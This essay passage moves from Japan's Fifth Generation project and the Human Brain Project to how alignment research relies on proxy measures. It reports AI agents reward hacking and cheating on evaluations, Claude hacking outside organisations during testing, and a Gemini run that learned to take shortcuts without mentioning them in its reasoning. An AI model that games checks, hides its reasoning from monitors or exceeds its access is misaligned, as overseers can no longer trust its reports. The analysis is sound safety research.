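ICOT based all its work on logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules, and the computer runs the program by trying to prove something from them. Suppose a program contains two facts, that Aiko is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yui, and a rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. When somebody asks who Yui's grandparent is, the computer matches the question with the rule, which leaves two smaller questions: who is a parent of Yui, and who is a parent of that person? It matches the first with the fact about Ken and the second with the fact about Aiko, and prints "Aiko". Each match counts as roughly one logical inference, so this answer takes about three.

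ICOT's researchers designed a language of this kind, KL1, for programs that run on many processors at once. They then built five models of a Parallel Inference Machine to run it. According to the government evaluation committee's *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* ("Final Evaluation Report on the Fifth Generation Computer Project", 1993), a model with 512 processors reached 156 million inferences a second, and a different design with 256 processors reached 153 million. Both were about 100 times as fast as a mainframe.

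Getting many processors to share this kind of work is difficult, because nobody knows in advance which parts of a proof will take longest. A simple measure of success is

efficiency = speed-up ÷ number of processors.

ICOT's theorem prover ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one, an efficiency of at least 78 per cent. A program for simulating circuits ran 166 times faster, an efficiency of 65 per cent. The theorem prover also solved some open mathematical problems in group theory. The programmers wrote the first version of the machine's operating system, about 44,000 lines of KL1, in about half a year.

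These were good results in computer science. But inferences per second is a proxy measure. It counts the steps in a proof, whatever the proof is about, so a machine can perform 150 million inferences a second about Yui's grandparents and still be unable to follow a conversation.

### How the goal moved

An attentive reader could notice early on that ICOT's emphasis had changed. In about the project's fourth year, Gaines wrote in *Sixth Generation Computing* that the institute had concentrated on machines for running logic programs and databases, and was doing no direct research on AI or on how people communicate with computers. This was a little harsh, since ICOT did have researchers working on grammar and on the meaning of conversations. But the 1982 announcement had heavily emphasised both subjects, and Gaines could see that most of the effort had gone elsewhere.

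At a conference on machine translation in September 1987, ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, described a narrower project. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) gave its objective as a new framework for computer technology, centred on an inference machine. He said the project "does not directly include machine translation", which he now described as a likely future application. Five years earlier, translation had been one of the 27 projects, with an accuracy target. Some of the work had moved openly to a sister project on electronic dictionaries, but the FGCS project was not going to produce the translator.

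By 1992 the project's stated goal included its method. According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, the purpose was to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing "using logic programming", and the prototype was now complete. The planners of 1981 had wanted a computer that could converse and translate, and logic programming was a means of building one. Under the later wording, a fast machine that ran logic programs would meet most of the goal.

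Here is how the results compare with five of the plan's targets:

| Target in the plan | Result by 1993 |
|---|---|
| Translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words | General tools for processing Japanese |
| Speech and picture systems for communicating with users | No working interface systems |
| A Go program as good as a strong amateur | A program that played Go |
| A machine for storing and using knowledge | An inference machine with a file system |
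| 100 to 1,000 million inferences a second | Just over 150 million |

The committee made its own comparison with the original goals but left out the targets for translation and Go. It gave the speed target as 100 million, the bottom of the original range, and said that ICOT had greatly exceeded it. It counted the knowledge machine as achieved because the inference machine had a file system. It was more open about speech and pictures. The researchers had discovered that a computer would need an enormous amount of organised background knowledge to understand either, so from the middle of the project they had concentrated on language and on ways to represent knowledge. This finding is useful, and Lenat was trying to solve the same problem with Cyc. The committee also admitted that many problems remained before anyone could build full practical systems.

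It still concluded that the project had developed the technology "defined at the outset" and opened up a new generation of computers. This is a clearer case of substitution than Cyc. ICOT's new goal, the inference machine, had been in the plan from the start as one component of the intended system. ICOT built that component, and the evaluators then judged the project largely by it.

### Friendly judges

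In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign researchers to assess its work. The German computer scientist Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it an outstanding success. He thought that checking the results against the 1981 report, the "accountant's way", would be rather meaningless for basic research. He also declined to judge the project by its economic effect, which he thought was probably close to zero so far. Instead he asked how the world differed from one without the project. By that standard he pointed to hundreds of young Japanese researchers with new skills and foreign contacts, and to the first large demonstration that one logical language could serve for everything from the operating system to the applications.

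His question helps us judge whether the money was well spent, but not whether ICOT built what it had promised. On the latter, Bibel said that the project had met its core targets, and that the public had mistaken a vision, included in the first report for political reasons, for a list of final goals. The public's mistake was somewhat understandable, because a plan for a translation system that handles 100,000 words at 90 per cent accuracy is more specific than a vision.

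Bibel disclosed that he had shared Fuchi's enthusiasm for logic since 1979 and acknowledged that readers might consider him biased. Most of the other judges had similar loyalties. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli researcher whose work had helped shape ICOT's choice of language, compared the evaluation workshop to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials who attended. Members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the officials to extend ICOT. Shapiro added that the speakers agreed so closely that perhaps they were right.

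Shapiro thought that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but he was disappointed that after ten years people still doubted the superiority of logic programming and commercial products were not well under way. ICOT's applications proved only that the approach was practical. He thought this was partly because ICOT had developed them itself in an artificial setting, and he proposed giving grants to outside groups who needed such programs for their own work. Those groups would have had no reason to keep using KL1 if something else worked better, so they would have given ICOT the feedback it lacked. Until then the software ran only on ICOT's own machines, which rapidly improving ordinary computers soon overtook.

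The headline of the New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) is much less flattering, but the article, like Bibel, reports that the project trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

### How the plan looked from abroad

Ten years earlier, the plan had frightened people. In a book about it, excerpted in Creative Computing (1984), Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that success would give Japan leverage over all kinds of industries at home and abroad. The United States government started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. Britain set up the Alvey Programme, and the European Community set up ESPRIT. Bibel counted Alvey, ESPRIT and MCC among the direct consequences of the Japanese project.

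Gaines explained why so many people believed in Japan's Fifth Generation project. Japan had recently overtaken Western companies in cars and semiconductors, so Western readers trusted its technical planning. Newspapers also confused the project with a separate Japanese programme to build ordinary supercomputers, which made both look more formidable. After years of scepticism and thin funding, AI researchers saw a foreign government declare their subject the basis of the next generation of computers, and their own governments were offering money to catch up. Saying that the Japanese were unlikely to succeed would have weakened the researchers' case for that money.

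Japan's Fifth Generation project still had admirers when it ended. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the British computer scientist Treleaven considered the making of the plan the most valuable part of the project, because it brought together the leading experts and built a consensus on the future. He thought the plan was as relevant at the end as it had been in 1982. If he was right, the plan had still not been carried out after ten years.

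### A human brain in ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), started simulating brain tissue in 2005 with his Blue Brain Project. His team recorded the electrical activity of individual neurons in slices of rat brain and sorted the neurons into types. They wrote equations to model each type, placed thousands of the model neurons in a virtual block of tissue, and connected them according to rules estimated from the slices. A supercomputer then calculated how the voltage in every part of every neuron changed over time. By 2009 the team had a model of about 10,000 neurons. That July, Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain, and that he could do it within ten years.

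A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so he needed a model 8.6 million times larger. That is about 23 doublings, or one every five months for ten years. If computers doubled in power every 18 months, they would become only about 100 times more powerful in that time. He would have to make up the remaining factor of 86,000 by buying more computers or simplifying the neurons.

The lack of measurements was a worse problem than the lack of computing power. Nobody had a map of the connections in a human or mouse brain. Biologists had published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but more than 20 years later they still could not simulate its behaviour.

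Markram knew that counting neurons was a poor measure of progress. In November 2009 a team at IBM announced a simulation with about a billion neurons, more than there are in a cat's cortex. Markram wrote the company an angry letter accusing it of deceiving the public, because each of its simulated neurons was little more than a point and had none of the structure of a real one. His complaint was fair, but other neuroscientists could make a similar one about him, because a simulation with realistic neurons will still not work like a brain if they are connected wrongly.

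In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of two scientific "flagships". The written proposal was more careful than the talk. It described six computing platforms for neuroscience, medicine and computing. The two closest to AI were for chips modelled on the brain and for connecting simulated brains to robots. But the simulated human brain had made the project famous.

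### The open letter and the mediation

In the spring of 2014 the project's leaders omitted cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core plan for the next phase. On 7 July a group of neuroscientists sent an open letter to the European Commission. More than 150 researchers signed it at first, and it had over 750 signatures by September.

The signatories wrote that many laboratories had refused to join from the beginning because the approach was too narrow, and that this narrowness created a significant risk that the project would miss its goals. They objected that the new plan narrowed the approach further and that the management was not open about its decisions. They asked for an independent review of the science and the management before the Commission renewed the funding, and said that if the project could not meet their conditions, the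 money should go to a wider range of neuroscience. If the Commission did not agree, they would boycott the partner projects that were supposed to bring in about half the budget.

Markram and his colleagues replied that neuroscientists were producing huge amounts of data with no way to fit it together, and that the project existed to provide one. Its core was meant to be computing infrastructure, and experiments on cognition could join as partner projects. This described the written proposal reasonably well, but it was harder to reconcile with the promise of a simulated brain, because you can't tell whether a simulated brain works without knowing how a real one produces behaviour.

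The project agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. Jülich was a partner in the project, so he was not a complete outsider, but his committee sided with the critics on most points when it reported in March 2015. It found that Markram chaired the decision-making bodies and also sat on the boards that were supposed to advise them. It reported that scientists were divided over simulating a whole brain from the bottom up, and that some considered this impossible in principle or at least within ten years. The committee recommended that the project change its management, bring back cognitive neuroscience, concentrate on tools that other researchers could use, and stop raising unrealistic expectations.

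Most of this happened. The board dissolved the three-man executive committee that included Markram, cognitive neuroscience came back, and the platforms became the main product. Katrin Amunts, a brain-mapping specialist from Jülich, later became scientific research director. Markram continued Blue Brain with Swiss funding. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons. A human brain has roughly 2.8 million times as many. By the time Blue Brain closed in December 2024, its aim was to reconstruct a mouse brain.

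The Human Brain Project changed its goal openly after a public argument, which is much closer to an honest change of plan than what happened at ICOT. The mediators also compared the promise with the work while the work could still change, whereas the evaluations of ICOT came as the project was ending.

### What existed in 2023

The project ended without producing a simulated human brain. Its main results were a set of research platforms, which continue under the name EBRAINS, and detailed atlases of the brain. To make the human atlas, researchers at Jülich cut several donated brains into thousands of very thin slices, stained the cells, marked where their density and arrangement changed, and combined the results. The atlas covers more than 200 areas. Because brains differ between people, it gives the probability that a given point belongs to a particular area.

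Engineers in Manchester and Heidelberg also built large computers that imitate networks of neurons in hardware. A group in Marseille made simplified models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. French hospitals began a trial of the method with several hundred patients.

The project's defenders have a good case that these things were worth having. Neuroscientists in different laboratories use different methods and formats, and few can get a grant to make their data compatible. An atlas or a shared simulator is useful even to people who don't want to simulate a whole brain. The epilepsy model may help patients even though it represents each brain region with a few equations and ignores individual neurons, which is nearly the opposite of Markram's approach.

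The case is weaker as a defence of the original decision. Work on the Jülich atlas and the Manchester computer had begun years before the project did, so some of it would probably have happened anyway. If the Commission had set out to buy atlases and shared software, it could have asked for competing bids and might have paid less. But it might never have committed €400 million to such unexciting work.

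### What the European critics could see

The neuroscientists of 2014 had better evidence than the people who read the Japanese plan in 1982. Markram had been simulating rat tissue for nine years, so they could compare his results with his forecast. They studied brains themselves and knew which measurements were missing. They had also seen the leaders remove a branch of research from the core of the project, which showed its priorities more clearly than its stated aims did. Foreign readers in 1982 had only a plan, because ICOT had just opened. The plan contained impressive numbers, but much of it described things nobody yet knew how to do.

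Western AI researchers could expect more funding if their governments believed in the Fifth Generation, so we should discount their early praise somewhat. The same applies to the later attack on the Human Brain Project, because many European neuroscientists expected less funding if the project went ahead unchanged, and some had just lost their place in it. The attack is more credible than the praise because the signatories made specific objections that others could check, and the mediators upheld most of them.

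Some outsiders saw problems with the plan in the 1980s. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and had worked for decades on giving programs common sense, visited ICOT in its early years. The plan depended on machines having common sense, but when he asked who was working on that, he was told that nobody was. He doubted that engineers on three-year loan from computer companies were suited to the problem, and by late 1983 he was pessimistic about ICOT solving it on time.

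## Chat assistants and alignment research today

Chat assistants have become the main route to powerful AI. The leading companies train large neural networks on text, train them further to converse, and then give them tools, so the same assistant that answers questions can also write software or work on a task for hours. A team that sets out to build a powerful AI and has only a chatbot after three years may now be on course.

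Good behaviour is also more informative now than it was for the imaginary kindness team, whose program, like ELIZA, had no goals. A current assistant can take actions, so it could fail a test of its behaviour by misreporting its work or breaking into a computer it was supposed to leave alone.

A company that sets out to sell a helpful assistant, and does so, has built what it intended. If it also counts the assistant's good behaviour as progress towards aligning much more capable AI, it could be building the wrong thing for that second goal. The assistant may be an early version of a Friendly AI, or it may be a stand-in that behaves well for reasons that will not last. Which it is depends partly on how developers produce the good behaviour.

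### How developers train an assistant

A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Developers train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The result can continue almost any text, including rude or false ones, so it is not yet an assistant.
2. The network writes two replies to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a person, or another AI model that follows written principles.
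3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts the raters' choices.
4. They adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely, with a limit on how far it may drift from its earlier behaviour.

The usual formula for the third step is

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If three out of four raters prefer A, the scores should differ by about 1.1. For the fourth step, the ideal result of the training is

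new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((score of A − score of B) ÷ β),

where β sets how strict the limit is. With β at 1, a difference of 1.1 triples the odds of A. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by nine. For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the code passes a set of tests.

Suppose a user asks whether a contract is safe to sign. Reply A is confident but misses a harmful clause, while reply B points out the clause but expresses uncertainty about it. If three quarters of the raters don't read the contract closely and prefer the confident reply, training triples the odds of the worse advice. The score measures what these raters approved of, based on what they could tell in the situations they saw.

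Automatic checks have the same weakness. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI safety and security, warns that developers who reward a model for passing a check may teach it to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a programming assistant might detect the tests and print the expected answers.

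Even with perfect raters, high scores would not show why a system behaves well. A system that cared about users would earn them, but so would one that cared only about scores, or one with many separate habits that happen to suit the requests in its training. All three would behave much alike in situations that resemble the training, but they could behave very differently if they had far more knowledge and freedom to act.

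### What good behaviour is evidence for

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, thinks careful developers can deal with this. In a late 2026 essay, he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, though never zero. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes his view that "it is possible to build AI safely" and his promise that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

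In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He thinks it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, but he grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems.

Recent measurements partly support Amodei. Gray Swan placed AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1 per cent. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 50.9 and 62.8 per cent for two other companies' models. Differences this large suggest that a developer's choices strongly affect how often its models cheat.

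Even the low rates are not negligible, because Gray Swan says that agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent cheats independently at each opportunity with probability p, then

chance of at least one cheat in 100 opportunities = 1 − (1 − p)^100.

At 0.8 per cent, this comes to 55 per cent, and at 4.1 per cent, it comes to more than 98 per cent. Most of these cheats would do little harm, but someone would have to find them.

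Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposing view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training adjusts a vast number of internal parameters until the outputs score well, and that nobody chooses which goals the model ends up with. They compare this to evolution. Our ancestors did better if they liked sweet and fatty food, because it was rich in energy. People who understand why they like sweet food have since invented sweeteners with no calories. In the same way, a model might pursue something that went together with high ratings during training but no longer does once the model has more options. It could do this while knowing exactly what its developers had wanted.

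They also argue that developers will not get to learn from their mistakes, because developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to resist correction, and the methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to resist. Amodei's approach depends on the systems in between giving enough warning.

The incidents of 2026 can support either view. In July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. This could show that failures are rare, or that testing does not prevent the failures that matter. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company first told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as a "misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. A pessimist would say the company was explaining the incidents away,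 but a test that accidentally connects a model to the real internet is a different failure from a model that seeks out victims.

Critics and defenders of the companies' training methods both have to count serious incidents as evidence against the methods and years without one as evidence for them. Suppose that a serious incident in a given year has a 20 per cent chance if the methods are sound and a 60 per cent chance if they are not. An incident then cuts the odds that the methods are sound to a third of what they were. A year without one doubles those odds, because such a year is twice as likely if the methods are sound (80 per cent against 40).

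That credit applies most directly to systems like those already observed. Extending it to a much more capable AI takes a further argument, and the credit is weaker still if the model can recognise a test, because a model with bad goals might then pass anyway. Mowshowitz wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this Google model was much more aware of being evaluated than its predecessors, and that it was unclear how much this affected its results.

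For people who share Amodei's view, low rates of misconduct and successful fixes count as evidence, and bad results should slow them down, as sometimes happens. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to understand a system's inner workings well enough to predict what it will do when it becomes more capable. When a researcher announced in October 2026 that most of a network's neurons are understandable, an OpenAI employee wrote that even Yudkowsky would have to become less pessimistic. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thought that Yudkowsky had become only slightly less pessimistic.

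### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Most claims of progress on safety rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether these scores measure safety or simply how capable a model is. They gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into a single capability score that accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the order is the same, and −100 per cent means that it is reversed. Here are some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

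| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to extract harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
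| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench measure capability about as well as an ordinary capability test does. A company could raise all three scores by training a bigger model, without any safety work. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

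The ETHICS and sycophancy results bear on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares. More capable models were better at recognising what people consider right, but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Even in these fairly weak systems, knowing more about good behaviour did not ensure better behaviour. But developers can see sycophancy and train against it, so the correlation for models of early 2024 may not hold for later ones.

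The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. A well-calibrated model knows how reliable it is, so it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. One popular measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, and lower is better. It breaks down into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of P × (1 − P),

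where P is the chance that an answer is right. Suppose that one model is right 90 per cent of the time and always claims to be 90 per cent sure, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and claims 60. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Across chat models, calibration as the Brier score measures it had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured only the calibration error, the correlation was 20.1 per cent.

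A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, users are better off. But the developer can't credit its safety research for the improvement, which would probably have come anyway. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Some of the causes it lists require no dishonesty. People assume that work from a safety team is safety research, and researchers describe ordinary work in terms of safety because grant-makers fund safety work. This is close to substitution, except that a whole field can do it without any one team deciding to.

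Two later audits found further problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models in a similar order. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the rankings were often weakly correlated and sometimes negatively correlated. When another language model did the grading, sharing that method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that safety may have many parts, in which case two good benchmarks could disagree.

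Their best example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

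Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π),

where π is the share of records that really are unsafe. In R-Judge this is 52.7 per cent, so the program scores 0.69 without reading anything. It would beat five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent.

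Another of the four, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, regardless of whether it refused. A weak model can therefore look safe because it tries the task and fails. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless. A buyer who chose a model by one of these scores could end up with the worst model on the other.

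### A Gemini training run

Proxies can also go wrong during training, where the effects are harder to see because the model itself changes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presented Google's safety work on its new model in October 2026, described one case. Like other recent models, Gemini writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google meant to penalise shortcuts in its answers, but the penalty accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

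To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

- Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

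Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning. If the 26 per cent rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, it took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80. The unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while the mentioned ones fell by only a tenth.

The formula for updating an assistant explains how this can happen. A shortcut that passes the tests earns a reward, but a penalty reduces that reward if the model announces the shortcut. Training therefore makes unannounced shortcuts more likely. This doesn't require the model to plan to deceive anyone, only to produce an unannounced shortcut occasionally so that training can reinforce it.

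Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. The model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking in the other one. This is only one pair of small runs, and the signs of hacking in the solutions measure it indirectly. But the comparison is a good example of a feedback loop, because Google checked what the model wrote against what it did. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

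Mowshowitz says Google was less careful with some of its other comparisons. He complains that it compared Argon with one older Gemini model on some measures and with a different one on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He found this clearest in the sycophancy results.

One accident cannot show how often training has such side effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which is training that uses rewards. Qualitative arguments currently dominate the subject, according to the paper. Such measurements could test part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, because their argument is about which traits training selects.

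### Sparse autoencoders against a simple baseline

If a model's behaviour is ambiguous evidence, researchers can look inside the model, which is the aim of interpretability. This field has also had trouble with proxies. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, and soon gave up. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

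Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …,

with nearly all of the strengths at zero. Researchers train it to reproduce the activity accurately while using as few directions as possible. They then look at the texts that activate a direction and give it a label, such as "God". McDermott's warning about wishful mnemonics applies to these labels. On closer inspection, a direction labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, and sometimes to text with no connection at all.

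Accuracy and sparseness are easy to measure, and researchers competed to improve them. But nobody has a list of the concepts that a model uses, so nobody could tell whether better numbers meant better understanding. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the tool could do a useful job, detecting requests with a harmful purpose.

The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest available. It multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Researchers find the weights from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 similar ones for checking. They held back another 3,850 from different sources, which used new ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless ones look harmful.

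Smith and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single direction from a sparse autoencoder could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 directions could, and it did well on similar requests but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful concepts would carry over to new situations better than thousands of arbitrary weights.

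They then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. The probe scored less than 0.002 lower on familiar examples and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had evidently lost information that mattered, although its reconstruction was good by the usual measure.

One could fairly object that "harmful purpose" may be a vague human category that no model represents in a few simple parts, and that a tool for understanding a model need not be the best tool for sorting requests. The autoencoder also helped the team find a flaw in an early version of the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so the competing probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team fixed this before the final comparison.

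Other tests make the result harder to dismiss. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on many datasets, and the simpler methods did better on average. They could also find flaws in the data without an autoencoder. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they argue that until researchers improve at some task that is useful in the real world, it is unclear whether they understand models any better.

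### Two interpretability teams change course

Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. In December 2025 the same team announced a broader change in direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once thought the field had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he now sees a high chance of it being a medium-sized one.

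This gives the team a better feedback loop, but it still has to rely on proxies. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a mostly favourable review of the new plan, warns that the more researchers optimise a practice task, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal it stands for. A team could become very good at detecting harmful requests in today's models while learning little about the goals of later ones.

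Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that the team had aimed to understand fully how a neural network works by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. The team had found a complete account difficult to achieve. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, alongside some basic science.

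Lindsey's reasons concern both the models and the research. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. There have also been more incidents in which investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. The team now relies on a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and Anthropic trains Claude itself to produce these translations. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Fluent sentences can easily persuade readers, as ELIZA's users showed, so each translation needs a separate check against what the model does.

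Neither change is substitution, because both teams said what they had been trying to do, admitted that it had gone less well than they hoped, and stated a new aim. MIRI did much the same when it gave up its private research programme in 2020. Unlike MIRI, the interpretability researchers had published their methods, so outsiders could run the comparisons too. Either change would become substitution only if the team later described its monitors as the full understanding it had originally promised.

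Openly changing course can still be a mistake. In October 2026, two months before Lindsey's post, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its early evidence and that neurons were mostly understandable. He separated each neuron's positive and negative activity and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves had one main function in the model Qwen3-32B. Mowshowitz considers it good work but warns that the figure is not directly comparable with earlier, much lower estimates. Researchers who knew what most neurons do would also still have to work out how billions of connections combine them into a decision. But if Cammarata is right, the original goal may be closer than it looked when the two teams moved away from it.

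### Who checks alignment research that AI writes

AI now does some of the research meant to make AI safe. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure covers more than alignment and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved. In their audit of safety benchmarks, Desai and colleagues disclose that language models helped write the code that processed their data.

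Some of this work is easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, and Desai and colleagues released their data so that others can repeat the analysis. It is much harder to check a claim that some training method will keep a far more capable system safe, because nobody can test the method on such a system yet. Reviewers have to judge the argument instead, and experts have disagreed about such arguments since the Singularity Institute's first years.

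The errors that people have already found in AI agents' work are worrying for research. An agent told to raise a safety score can improve safety or exploit how the score works, and Gray Swan found in its tests that models differ widely in how often they choose to cheat. Errors can also look innocent. An agent that didn't notice the question marks in Google DeepMind's data could have reported a nearly perfect detector of harmful requests when it was only detecting punctuation.

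Cheap research also produces more coincidences. Wang and colleagues first compared two safety measures on seven models and found an apparent trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. On 18 models it disappeared. They calculated that a quarter of random groups of seven would show a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. If an agent made ten independent comparisons of this kind,

chance of at least one striking result = 1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94 per cent.

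A human team might make one such comparison in a week and be suspicious of the result. An agent could make hundreds overnight and write up the best ten, each with correct calculations. Reviewers would need to see every comparison it tried, including those with uninteresting results.

The obvious way to keep up is to have AI review the work as well. This should catch many ordinary mistakes, but two copies of one model probably share blind spots because they had the same training. Models from different companies might do better, although they learn from much of the same text.

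Human researchers can test AI reviewers by planting errors in finished papers. If a reviewer finds 18 out of 20, they have some reason to trust it to catch similar errors. But they can plant only the kinds of errors they know about, which excludes false assumptions that the whole field shares.

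## Neural networks: a project that looked like a failure and was not

Today's AI assistants run on neural networks, a technology that most AI researchers gave up on twice. Anyone who draws warning signs from Cyc or the Fifth Generation project should test them on neural networks too, because for decades many of those signs would have wrongly suggested that neural networks were a failure.

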